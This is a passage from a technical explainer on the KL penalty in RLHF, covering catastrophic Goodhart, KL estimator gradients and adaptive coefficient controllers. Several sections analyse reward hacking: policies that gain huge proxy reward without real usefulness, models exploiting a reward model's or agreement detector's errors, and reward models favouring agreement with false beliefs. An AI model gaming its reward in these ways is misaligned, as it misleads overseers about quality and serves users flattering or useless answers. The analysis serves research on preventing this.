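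Raising β would reduce this bias but also weaken everything useful in the reward. Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing responses. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the two averages, or zero if that is negative. With equal spreads, this penalty is δ for any β. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and the language model may learn to exploit the detector's errors. They have not yet tested the correction in training.

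### When no coefficient is large enough

All these examples depend on the assumption that a larger β keeps the damage small. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this assumption can fail. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. If U is heavy-tailed under the reference model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

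A policy can raise the total probability of responses with reward above some large threshold t to 1/t, while leaving the relative probabilities of other responses unchanged. This raises the mean reward by about 1 or more. The KL divergence is approximately 1/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of those high-reward responses increased. The table compares a heavy tail, where the reference model's probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with an exponential tail, where it is exp(−t).

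| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the KL penalty for the same gain shrinks towards zero, and the penalty for larger gains eventually becomes just as small. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum at any β. The tilted posterior's normalising constant Z is infinite for every positive β, so the posterior does not exist.

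If the true utility V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model must have almost the same average utility as that model. The policy can still earn an enormous proxy reward while being no more useful than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

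The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow, which could still improve utility. They also prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the utility of the tilted posterior grows without limit as β approaches zero.

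One study examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat were approximately Gaussian, and so were the smaller model's rewards for random tokens. The larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. To probe the extreme tail, the researchers searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The highest-scoring sequence had a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the language model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02.

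This suggests that heavy tails aren't a problem for these reward models, although light-tailed rewards don't prove light-tailed errors, and a stronger search might find higher rewards. A bounded reward, such as a pass/fail check, rules out heavy tails. Clipping an unbounded reward does too, but it can create a new error. For example, an agent that trades stocks would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if its reward were the same for both.

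Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good result when the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues explain the declining gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment this way. In an example adapted from theirs, the quality of responses has a standard normal distribution. The reward is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the average, but has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for the ordinary responses in between. With an exact reward for every response, the tilted posterior's average quality would be 1 at β = 1 and 2 at β = 0.5. With these errors, it is 0.46 and 0.49. The highest scores mostly belong to ordinary responses with large positive errors, and lowering β can never raise the average quality above 1.

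### Discounting uncertain rewards

A single coefficient can't correct this, because the reward is reliable for some responses and unreliable for others. A developer who can estimate the uncertainty of each score can discount each one separately. Suppose the score of response y has a Gaussian error with standard deviation s(y). On average, the error multiplies the weight exp(r/β) by exp(s²/(2β²)), so responses with uncertain scores gain probability even when their errors average zero. Subtracting s²/(2β) from the reward cancels this gain. In the example, the average quality rises back to 1/β. The discount has to grow as β falls, because a smaller coefficient amplifies overestimates.

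Another way is to shrink each score towards the mean, by more when the score is less reliable. If true rewards have variance σ² and a score's error has variance s², the best estimate multiplies the score's distance from the mean by σ²/(σ² + s²). The evidence weight then varies by response. It is 1/β when s is zero and 1/(2β) when s equals σ, as if the developer had doubled β for that response alone. Unlike a change in β, shrinkage can reverse the ranking of two responses. With a mean of 0 and σ = 1, a score of 3 with s = 1.5 shrinks to 0.92, while a score of 2 with s = 0.2 shrinks to 1.92.

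Developers can estimate s by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores disagree, or they can skip the estimate and use the lowest score. Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that training on the best-fitting reward can fail where training on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant responses. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, and Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that ensembles reduce over-optimisation. An ensemble can detect only the errors on which its members disagree. If all the reward models learned from raters who favour agreeable answers, they would all overrate such answers, and the similarity of their scores would make those scores look reliable.

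### A better reward or a better prior?

When Korbak and Perez presented the Bayesian view to other alignment researchers in 2022, Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, questioned whether staying close to the prior should be a goal. He thought a model should usually give the response that looks best in light of its beliefs, with no randomness left. He argued that developers who want variety should include it in the reward, since the distribution of internet text is a poor guide to how varied ten attempts at a task should be. In the long term, he thought it would be better to capture what people care about more accurately and then optimise it. He saw the KL penalty as useful mainly for keeping the model exploring and slowing its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

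Evan Hubinger disagreed. He doubted that people could ever give good feedback on whether a model is telling the truth, and he thought staying close to existing data was an important protection against bad feedback. He also wanted the trained model to be a conditional of the original, meaning the distribution the original would have if some stated condition were true. This matters most to someone who wants a model that predicts the world, because feedback then selects among the original model's predictions without replacing them.

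The value of β alone doesn't settle whether the result is a genuine conditional. For any reward with a maximum r_max, we can draw responses from the reference model and accept each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). The accepted responses follow the tilted posterior exactly, so the posterior is always the reference model conditioned on acceptance. It is harder to tell whether acceptance corresponds to anything we would want to condition on. It does when the reward is the log-probability that a response is inoffensive, and when the reward is pass/fail and β approaches zero, so Hubinger's requirement can be compatible with a very small coefficient. With an arbitrary learned score, acceptance may have no meaning outside the formula.

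Korbak suggested that internet text might already reflect human knowledge and values well enough to need only a modest correction. The reward model would then only need to work on text similar to the prior's, so it would have less to learn. He argued that a perfect reward model is probably unrealistic and that a Bayesian shouldn't trust an imperfect one blindly. He accepted that the answer depends on the model's purpose. Closeness to the prior may be only a means to an end for an agent that makes decisions, but it may be valuable in itself for a system that answers questions.

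Gao and colleagues found that better reward models raised the achievable gold reward and a KL penalty didn't, which gives Christiano some support. But their gold standard was itself a reward model, so the experiment couldn't detect mistakes that human raters make. Hubinger's doubt is based on those mistakes, and Shapira and colleagues found that reward models can still score agreement with a false belief above a correction after preference training.

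## Does training reach the posterior that the coefficient names?

The KL coefficient β defines a target that training may not reach. The trained model also depends on the number of steps, the learning rate, the algorithm's limits on each update, and how the code estimates the gradient of the KL penalty.

Under the Gaussian formula with σ_r = 1, a β of 0.02 puts the optimum 1,250 nats from the reference model. Real runs stay much closer. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6, 8 or 10 nats in different experiments, and the KL divergence in Bai and colleagues' runs typically stayed below 100. An optimum at 10 nats would need a β of 0.22 under the same formula.

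Part of the mismatch comes from the formula. An optimum at 1,250 nats has a mean reward 50 standard deviations above the reference model's, and a Gaussian distribution puts only one response in 10^545 that high. GPT-2, the model Ziegler and colleagues trained, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^113 continuations of 24 tokens, so a Gaussian can't describe their rewards that far out. If the reward has a maximum, so does the KL divergence, and that maximum may be far below 1,250 nats. The formula also assumes that training reaches the optimum.

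### How far a run gets before it stops

An idealised run shows how the length of training competes with β. Suppose that training continuously changes the log-probability of each response in proportion to its penalised reward, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), minus the current average of that quantity. The model is then a tilted posterior at every moment, with an evidence weight of

λ = (1 − exp(−βs))/β

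Here s is the amount of training, roughly the number of steps times the learning rate. It is scaled so that, without a penalty, one unit of s adds one nat of log-odds per unit of reward. When βs is large, λ is close to 1/β and the run has reached its target. When βs is small, λ is close to s, whatever β is. The table shows a run that stops at s = 5.5, with Gaussian rewards and σ_r = 1.

| β | KL reached (nats) | KL at the optimum (nats) |
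|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 8.9 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 13.6 | 1,250 |
| 0.001 | 15.0 | 500,000 |
| 0 | 15.1 | none |

At β = 1, the coefficient determines the result. Between β = 0.02 and β = 0.001, it hardly affects the result, because training ends long before the penalty can balance the reward. The run at β = 0.02 finishes 13.6 nats from the reference model and about 1,000 nats from its target posterior.

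In the last row there is no penalty, yet the model is exactly the tilted posterior for β = 1/5.5, or about 0.18. Early stopping therefore acts as an implicit KL penalty whose coefficient falls as training continues. The formula also implies that halving β multiplies the evidence weight by a factor between 1 and 2, depending on how close the run is to its target. The experiment on formatting rewards found a factor of about 1.4, which is consistent with this, although other explanations would fit too.

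A real network shares its parameters across all responses and learns from noisy samples, so it can leave this path. Ziegler and colleagues measured how far it does. For one experiment they replaced the human labelers with a known reward, a classifier's log-odds that a text is positive, which let them estimate the optimum without training. They sampled many continuations from a 124-million-parameter reference model, weighted each by exp(r/β), and calculated the mean reward. This gave them the best reward available at each KL divergence, which they then compared with the reward reached by models trained with PPO on the same classifier.

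After 2 million continuations, the number used in the main experiments, the PPO models earned significantly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. Longer training largely closed the gap. A model below the optimal curve isn't a tilted posterior for any β, so the shorter runs hadn't simply stopped partway along that curve. Some of their KL divergence came from changes that earned no reward. The comparison covers only moderate divergences, because sampling can't estimate an optimum made up of continuations that the reference model almost never produces. PPO kept earning more reward at larger divergences, but the size of the gap there is unknown.

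Ziegler and colleagues also noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. The optimal policy is unique, so it can have at most one of those KL divergences.

### Clipping

PPO has a second implicit penalty, called clipping. PPO samples a batch of responses and then makes several passes over them; Ziegler and colleagues used four. For each token, it compares the current probability with the probability at the time of sampling. Once their ratio has moved more than a set amount from 1, commonly 20%, in the direction given by the sign of the advantage, the token stops contributing to the gradient.

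Clipping limits how far the model moves from the version that generated the batch, regardless of its distance from the reference model. If all 24 tokens of a continuation became 20% more probable, the continuation's log probability would rise by 24 × ln 1.2, or 4.4 nats. Three such batches would exceed the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for sentiment, and their runs had about 2,000 batches. Clipping therefore controls how fast the model moves, while the length of the run and the learning rate control how far it goes.

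When Korbak presented the Bayesian view in 2022, Jacob Hilton, who worked with Gao and Schulman on the over-optimisation experiments, responded that he expected any reasonable way of limiting change to be able to work as long as developers optimise only a little. He also expected that with well-tuned PPO they can remove the KL penalty from the reward. Korbak found this plausible and replied that early stopping and clipping act through implicit KL penalties, so we can still see the result as an updated prior.

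The idealised run supports both of them. It still produces a tilted posterior without an explicit penalty, but the training schedule sets the evidence weight. Korbak's reply is weaker for real networks, because the gap Ziegler and colleagues found means a model can stay near the prior without matching the posterior for any coefficient.

Hilton added that with much more optimisation, developers would have to balance trying new responses against exploiting known good ones. Korbak agreed that poor exploration could make distribution collapse worse, but said that the optimal policy itself was the problem. With a very small β and an imperfect reward, stopping short of the posterior may keep the model usable.

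### Three ways to estimate the KL divergence

There are too many possible responses to sum the KL divergence over all of them, so training code estimates it from samples. John Schulman describes three common estimators, usually called k1, k2 and k3, in an informal note. Here ρ is π_ref(y)/π(y), the reference model's probability of a sampled response divided by the trained model's. The table applies the estimators to the two-response example from the start, where the reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the trained model gives each 0.5. The true KL divergence is 0.22 nats.

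| Estimator | Formula | Value on a sample of A | Value on a sample of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log ρ | −0.47 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| k2 | ½ (log ρ)² | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| k3 | ρ − 1 − log ρ | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The k1 estimator is the log-ratio itself. It is right on average, but according to *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, it has notoriously high variance and can be negative, even though the KL divergence never is. The k3 estimator adds ρ − 1 to k1. This term averages zero over the trained model's samples, so k3 is also right on average. It usually has lower variance than k1 and is never negative. The k2 estimator is slightly wrong on average.

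But training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, and differentiating a good estimate of the divergence doesn't necessarily give a good estimate of its gradient. Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that changing the model changes both an estimator's value on each sample and how often each sample occurs. The correct gradient of the estimator's average includes both effects.

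Code usually captures only one of the two changes, either in how often each sample appears or in the estimate's value for it. If a developer adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it automatically, the software treats the samples as fixed, so the gradient leaves out the change in their frequency. If the developer subtracts the estimate from the reward as a plain number, the update includes the change in frequency but leaves out the change in value. The next table gives the average gradient with respect to B's log-odds in the example. The gradient of the true KL divergence is 0.347.

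| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient | What β multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | 0.347 | The KL divergence |
| k1 | Loss | 0 | Noise |
| k2 | Loss | 0.347 | The KL divergence |
| k3 | Loss | 0.300 | The KL divergence averaged over the reference model's samples |
| k3 | Reward | 0.047 | The first KL gradient minus the second |

With k1 in the loss, the software differentiates only log π(y), since log π_ref(y) is constant. That derivative averages to zero over the model's own samples because probabilities sum to one. The penalty therefore has no systematic effect at any β, and a larger β only adds noise. The same fact makes k1 correct in the reward, because the gradient term omitted there also averages to zero.

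With k3 in the loss, which is GRPO's penalty, the gradient of the log term again averages to zero, so all the regularisation comes from the ρ − 1 term, which was added only to reduce variance. Tang and Munos show that multiplying ρ − 1 by any constant c leaves the estimator correct on average but multiplies its expected gradient by c. Setting c to 2 doubles the regularisation and setting it to 0 removes it, while the reported β stays the same.

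Putting k3 in the loss moves the optimum away from the tilted posterior by an amount that depends on β. Suppose B has a reward of 1 and A has a reward of 0. At β = 0.5, the true KL penalty and k3 in the loss both give B a probability of about 65%. At β = 0.1, the true penalty gives B 99.98%, while k3 in the loss gives it 92%.

The last row of the table is the most dangerous. Suppose a response is four times rarer than under the reference model, so that ρ = 4. The correct penalty on a sample of it is −1.39β, which is a bonus that makes the response more common again. But the k3 estimate is 4 − 1 − 1.39 = 1.61, so using k3 in the reward subtracts 1.61β from the response's reward. This can make the response even rarer, which increases the next deduction.

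Long responses add a further difficulty because most token-by-token penalties, including the one in Thinking Machines' code, leave out a token's effect on later departures from the reference model. Tang and Munos find that when k3 is used in the loss, the sum of its gradients over tokens isn't the gradient, or even part of the gradient, of any standard divergence between whole responses.

### What the estimators do in practice

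Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a problem with 100 possible responses, where they could calculate the tilted posterior exactly. With the correct gradient, the model stopped a small distance from the posterior, and that distance shrank as they used more samples per update. With k3 in the loss, more samples didn't remove the error, because the model was converging to the other optimum. With k1 in the loss, the model got no closer to the posterior.

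They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 maths problems with a pass/fail reward. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient produced nearly the same reward at each KL divergence, and they saw the same pattern at other coefficients. With k1 in the loss, the model reached the same reward at a higher KL divergence. They suggest that choosing between k3 in the loss and the correct gradient matters little near the reference model, where the two divergences are almost equal. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it initially differed from greatly. In that test, the correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while k3 in the loss made little progress. Gradients for the whole response reduced the divergence even faster.

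In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four combinations over a wider range of coefficients, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same kind of maths problems.

| Combination | Result |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1, and for Qwen at some values |
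| k3 in the loss | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

Where training with k1 in the loss was stable, the models performed about as well as with no penalty, as expected from the zero gradient. Of the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward gave better models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, scores with k1 in the reward were 6% higher in relative terms on maths tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, they were 16% higher on maths and 4% higher on the sciences.

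Shah and colleagues recommend k1 in the reward as the default. But they compared it with k3 in the loss at the same β, which doesn't necessarily restrain the two equally. Performance fell as β rose in both, so k3 in the loss may have done worse partly because its penalty was stronger. There is some evidence for this in their measurements, where models trained with k3 in the loss had a lower average divergence from the reference model over the reference model's samples, though they say this doesn't explain the difference in performance. A comparison at equal KL divergence would help to settle the question, and in Tang and Munos's comparison of that kind the difference nearly vanished.

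All this assumes that the responses come from the current model. Large systems often train on responses from a slightly older copy to save time, and then none of the four combinations has the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way and found that training was unstable without a penalty, but that the two stable combinations prevented the instability at β = 0.005.

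Another approach trains directly towards the tilted posterior π*. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) describes a loss of ½ (log π(y) − log π*(y))², which is k2 with the posterior in place of the reference model. On samples from the current model, the loss has the same average gradient as KL(π‖π*). On samples from another model, the gradient differs, but the minimum is still π* if those samples cover every response that π* can produce. The loss requires the constant Z, which developers estimate from a batch.

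Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a version of this loss in which the reference is the model that wrote the samples. This changes what β means, because each round starts from a new prior. If every round used the same reward and reached its optimum, the evidence weights would add up, and after ten rounds the model would be the original one tilted by the reward with weight 10/β.

### Training with no penalty

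At β = 0, the formula for the tilted posterior no longer defines a distribution, and nothing in the objective favours policies near the starting model. Models trained this way still often stay fairly close to it. Lambert shows a training run of about a million responses on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 in which the reward climbs while the KL divergence rises and then fluctuates.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied this tendency by comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, using GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL term, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Both methods reached similar scores on the new tasks, but supervised fine-tuning did so by degrading the model's old abilities, which reinforcement learning left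 almost unchanged.

The KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. In a small image-classification problem, a curve fitted to the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whichever method had produced the model. For the language models, a fitted curve explained 71%. Both figures use the divergence averaged over the original model's outputs. The divergence used in RLHF, which is averaged over the trained model's outputs, explained 93% in the small problem, and measures of how much the weights had changed explained between 34% and 58%.

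Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the closeness to on-policy sampling, in which the model learns from its own responses. This training can reinforce only responses the model already produces with some probability, whereas training on example answers can move it toward any response. To test this explanation, they trained one model only on its own correct answers, and it stayed about as close to the starting model as one trained with GRPO. A model trained on good and bad answers written in advance moved about as far away as one trained with supervised fine-tuning.

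This tendency doesn't guarantee the closest solution. In the image problem, a network trained to imitate the labels that give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. The tendency also doesn't always prevent forgetting. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems with GRPO, and on many other tasks one model improved and the other got worse.

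### A vanishing coefficient and none

Two theoretical analyses differ on where training without a KL penalty ends. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a pass/fail reward and under regularity conditions, training converges to the always-passing policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If the network can represent every distribution, that policy is the filtered model, which is also the limit of the tilted posterior as β goes to zero. Cheng and colleagues find the filtered model only when β is positive but vanishingly small. They treat a response as a reasoning strategy followed by an answer, and state that with no KL term the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable before training.

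The difference seems to come from how each analysis models an update. Shenfeld and colleagues treat it as a step towards the model's own passing samples, which preserves their relative probabilities. Cheng and colleagues follow the gradient with respect to the softmax scores that determine each strategy's probability. That gradient is proportional to the strategy's current probability, so if two strategies both pass and one is nine times as common, its score rises nine times as fast. The common strategy's share grows even though both earn the same reward. The effect weakens as the pass rate approaches 100%, so a run of ordinary length may not collapse completely onto one strategy.

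A positive β opposes this drift by pulling the passing strategies back towards their original proportions. The pull is proportional to β, so a smaller coefficient takes longer to have an effect. In the idealised run, it takes about 1/β units of training, which is 1,000 units at β = 0.001, and the runs in the table stopped at 5.5. Cheng and colleagues let training converge at each β before they take β to zero. A developer who fixes the number of steps and keeps reducing β will instead approach the result of training with no penalty.

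## How do adaptive controllers set the coefficient during training?

A developer can choose a target KL divergence in advance and have the training code adjust β until the model reaches it. Ziegler and colleagues did this because runs with the same β but different random seeds reached different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. Under the Gaussian formula, an optimum at 10 nats gains 29% more reward than one at 6 nats, so one method could appear better than another only because its run reached a higher KL divergence.

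### Ziegler and colleagues' controller

After each update, they measure the KL divergence from the reference model and calculate the relative error, clipped to ±0.2:

e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

They then multiply β by 1 + 0.1e. The table shows the result for a target of 8 nats.

| Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | Error after clipping | Change in β per update |
|---|---|---|---|
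| 4 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −2% |
| 7.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1% |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 8.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +1% |
| 16 | 1 | 0.2 | +2% |

At 16 nats, twice the target, β grows by 2% per update and takes 35 updates to double, and it would grow no faster at 160 nats. The style runs had about 2,000 updates, so β had time to change by many orders of magnitude, but it could not respond quickly to a sudden jump in KL.

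Clipping limits how much a noisy KL measurement can change the coefficient. At a Gaussian optimum 8 nats from the reference model, the log-ratios of individual responses have a standard deviation of 4 nats. An average over 1,024 responses, the batch size in the style tasks, has a standard error of 0.13 nats. With 8 responses, the standard error would be 1.4 nats, and chance alone could bring the measured error close to the clipping limit.

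In one test, Ziegler and colleagues set the KL target to 8 nats and compared models trained directly on a sentiment classifier's score with models trained on reward models fitted to the classifier's simulated choices. Over five seeds, between 20,000 and 60,000 choices were enough for the second group to do nearly as well as the first. Because all the runs had the same KL target, a difference in reward was more likely to come from the reward models than from how far each run had moved from the original model.

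A log-space proportional controller changes log β in proportion to the error. This makes log β a running total of past errors, which control engineers would call integral control. Old errors can stay in the total after they no longer apply, a problem engineers call windup. Training starts at zero KL divergence, far below the target, so β falls by 2% per update while the model is still approaching the target. If β starts at 0.25 and the approach takes 100 updates, β falls to 0.033. Getting back to 0.25 then takes another 102 updates at the maximum rate, during which the model can overshoot the target.

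### PPO's earlier rule

Lambert points out that adaptive penalties are older than RLHF. When Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in 2017, they described a version with an adaptive KL penalty as an alternative to clipping. This version doubles β when the measured KL divergence is more than 1.5 times the target and halves β when it is less than the target divided by 1.5. When the divergence is twice the target, this rule doubles β in one update, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' controller takes 35 updates to do so.

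PPO's rule controls the KL divergence between the model before an update and the model after it, so it limits the speed of training. Its β is a temperature on the evidence in a single update, with the previous model as the prior. The rule used by Ziegler and colleagues instead controls the divergence from the fixed reference model. Limiting each update does not limit the total divergence. Under the Gaussian formula, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance travelled, so 100 steps of 0.001 nats in the same direction end 10 nats from the start.

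The names of settings and metrics can make it hard to tell KL against the reference model from KL between consecutive versions of the model being trained. In the documentation for version 0.11.4 of the TRL library, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* lists "target", with a default of 6, for the controller, and "target_kl", with a default of 1, for an optional early stop when the model moves too far from the version that wrote the current batch. The current edition of *PPO Trainer* warns that its logged metrics for the two kinds of KL are not the same.

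### The version in TRL

For years, adaptive control was the default in TRL. Its controller used the same clipped error e, but multiplied β by

1 + e × n/horizon

where n is the number of responses in the batch. The horizon sets the speed of the adjustment, and a larger one makes it slower. The defaults were an initial β of 0.2, a target of 6 nats, a horizon of 10,000 and batches of 128. With these values, β can change by at most 0.26% per update, so doubling it takes about 271 updates, or 35,000 responses. Ziegler and colleagues' controller also needs about 35,000 responses at their batch size of 1,024, so the default horizon gives roughly the same speed per response.

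RL4LMs, another open library for reinforcement learning on text, keeps the original factor of 0.1 per update regardless of batch size. With batches of 128, its β could double in about 4,500 responses, nearly eight times as fast as TRL's. Two projects that both report "adaptive KL control" with a target of 6 may therefore adjust β at quite different rates.

Hugging Face removed the controller when it rewrote its PPO trainer after version 0.11.4. The current trainer uses a fixed coefficient, 0.05 by default, and has no setting for a KL target. Other libraries still offer the controller. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* contains a version with a target and a horizon, and *AdaptiveKLController* documents one for PyTorch's reinforcement learning library.

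### The coefficient as a Lagrange multiplier

Choosing a KL target amounts to setting a KL budget K and looking for the β, the Lagrange multiplier, at which the optimum uses exactly that budget. For any positive β, the largest possible value of

E[r] − β(KL − K)

is β log Z + βK. No model within the budget can earn more than this, because for such a model the term subtracted from the reward is zero or negative. The lowest of these upper bounds is the best reward available. To find it, we differentiate the bound with respect to β, which gives

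K − KL(β)

where KL(β) is the divergence of the tilted posterior for that β. If the posterior is over budget, the derivative is negative and raising β lowers the bound. If it is under budget, lowering β does. The minimum is where the posterior's divergence equals K.

Ziegler and colleagues' controller moves β in the same direction as this calculation, but it uses the measured divergence of the model in training, while the calculation uses the divergence of the optimum for the current β. The model may be far from that optimum. For example, its divergence may be 3 nats and rising, with a β that would eventually take it to 20, but the controller lowers β further because 3 is below the target.

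Researchers in robotics and control used the constrained version before RLHF existed. Peters, Mülling and Altün introduced relative entropy policy search in 2010. In this method, the user limits the KL divergence of each policy update from the data collected so far, and the algorithm finds the temperature by minimising a bound like the one above. Abdolmaleki and colleagues introduced maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) in 2018, which finds its temperature in a similar way. Both methods, like PPO's rule, limit how far each update moves the policy.

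Multipliers that depend only on accumulated error respond slowly. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel addressed this with PID control, which adds a term proportional to the current error and another proportional to its rate of change. The multiplier can then rise while the constrained quantity is still approaching its limit. They developed the method for safety constraints, but the same terms could reduce overshoot in a KL controller.

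For a Gaussian reward, no controller is needed to find the answer. Solving KL = σ_r²/(2β²) for β gives

β = σ_r/√(2K)

With σ_r = 1 and a budget of 8 nats, β is 1/√16, or 0.25. If β settles far from this value, either the reward distribution isn't Gaussian or the run hasn't reached the optimum.

Some KL budgets are too large for the tilted posterior to reach at any β. If every prompt has a pass/fail reward and a reference pass rate of 10%, the posterior can't move more than 2.3 nats from the reference. With a target of 8 nats, the constraint never binds, so the correct β is zero. A controller that adjusts β by multiplying it by a positive factor can't reach zero, so it keeps shrinking β by 2% per update, to less than a thousandth of its initial value after 350 updates.

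### The evidence weight becomes an output

A developer who fixes the coefficient decides how much each unit of reward should count, and this determines how far the model moves. If the developer sets a KL budget instead, they choose the distance, and the evidence weight 1/β follows from the reward. The tilted posterior has the same form in both cases, but a developer who sets a budget has made no claim about the strength of the evidence.

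Choosing β to meet a KL budget makes the result independent of the reward's units, because doubling every reward doubles the β that meets the budget. It also discards any information in the reward's size. The table compares a fixed β of 0.25 with a budget of 8 nats for three Gaussian rewards in units of the raters' log-odds.

| Reward | σ_r | KL at a fixed β of 0.25 (nats) | β for a budget of 8 nats | Evidence weight under the budget |
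|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters often agree | 1 | 8 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Raters choose almost at random | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.025 | 40 |
| Overfitted reward model with inflated gaps | 3 | 72 | 0.75 | 1.3 |

In the second row, raters barely distinguish between responses, and the reward model's scores correctly reflect this. A fixed coefficient leaves the language model almost unchanged. The controller lowers β until the same weak preferences have moved the language model 8 nats, which is like counting each fitted preference as 40 independent raters instead of 4. The controller would still move the model 8 nats if the reward were pure noise.

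The third row shows the case for a budget. The reward model's gaps are exaggerated, and at a fixed coefficient the target is 72 nats away. A budget prevents this even if nobody notices the exaggeration. Developers therefore have a reason to fix β if they trust the reward model's scale, and to fix the KL divergence if they trust only its ranking.

Gao and colleagues' results partly support the second approach. A developer who had found the KL distance at which gold reward peaked for one language model could have reused it as the target for the other. But a target that suits a good reward model would be too high for a bad one, and a controller can't detect the peak because it measures only KL distance.

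The controller measures the average KL divergence over a batch and sets one β for all prompts, so it doesn't equalise movement between them. Suppose half the prompts have σ_r = 1 and half have σ_r = 0.1. With an average budget of 8 nats, β is 0.18, and the optimal policy moves 15.8 nats from the reference on the first half and 0.16 on the second. Strong evidence still counts for more than weak evidence within the run, although the overall weight depends on the budget.

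The final value of β is informative only if both β and the KL divergence have settled. If β is still rising when the run stops, its final value corresponds to a model closer to the reference than the one the developer has. A report of an adaptive run should therefore give the KL target, the measured KL divergence and how β changed during training.

### When the controller goes wrong

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, used PPO with and without adaptive control to train a 125-million-parameter model on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. With the controller, which started at β = 0.05, the reward began to fall midway through the run. They attribute this to the model having moved so far from the reference that the KL penalty grew large enough to dominate the reward. Without any KL penalty, the reward rose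 higher, but the model moved much further from the reference.

In windup, β would keep rising while the KL divergence is above the target, until the model can improve its objective more by moving back toward the reference model than by earning reward. A falling reward isn't necessarily a malfunction, though. Under the Gaussian formula with σ_r = 1, a model that overshoots to 18 nats and returns to 8 to meet the target loses 2 of its 6 units of reward. The ablation used a single seed and had no run with a fixed positive coefficient, so it can't separate the effect of adjusting β from the effect of having a penalty. There was also some instability without the controller.

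The paper that introduced the APA algorithm compared it with PPO, using three seeds in the main experiments. PPO became more stable as models grew, and at 6 billion parameters it controlled the KL divergence slightly better than APA did. APA has a fixed coefficient and trains the model to match a tilted distribution by minimising the squared difference in log-probabilities. In the paper's experiments, this coefficient directly controlled how far the model moved, but it still needed tuning. It was set to 0.1 in most experiments but to 1 for Dolly, a 7-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

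Adaptive controllers still need tuning. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write in combinations of styles, such as negative and informal, using rewards from classifiers. They used TRL's adaptive control, but still searched over initial coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20 nats. In their experience, larger divergences went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. They wouldn't have needed to discard those runs if the controller had reliably held the divergence at a moderate target. The initial value can matter because TRL's default controller takes 271 updates to raise the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.4.

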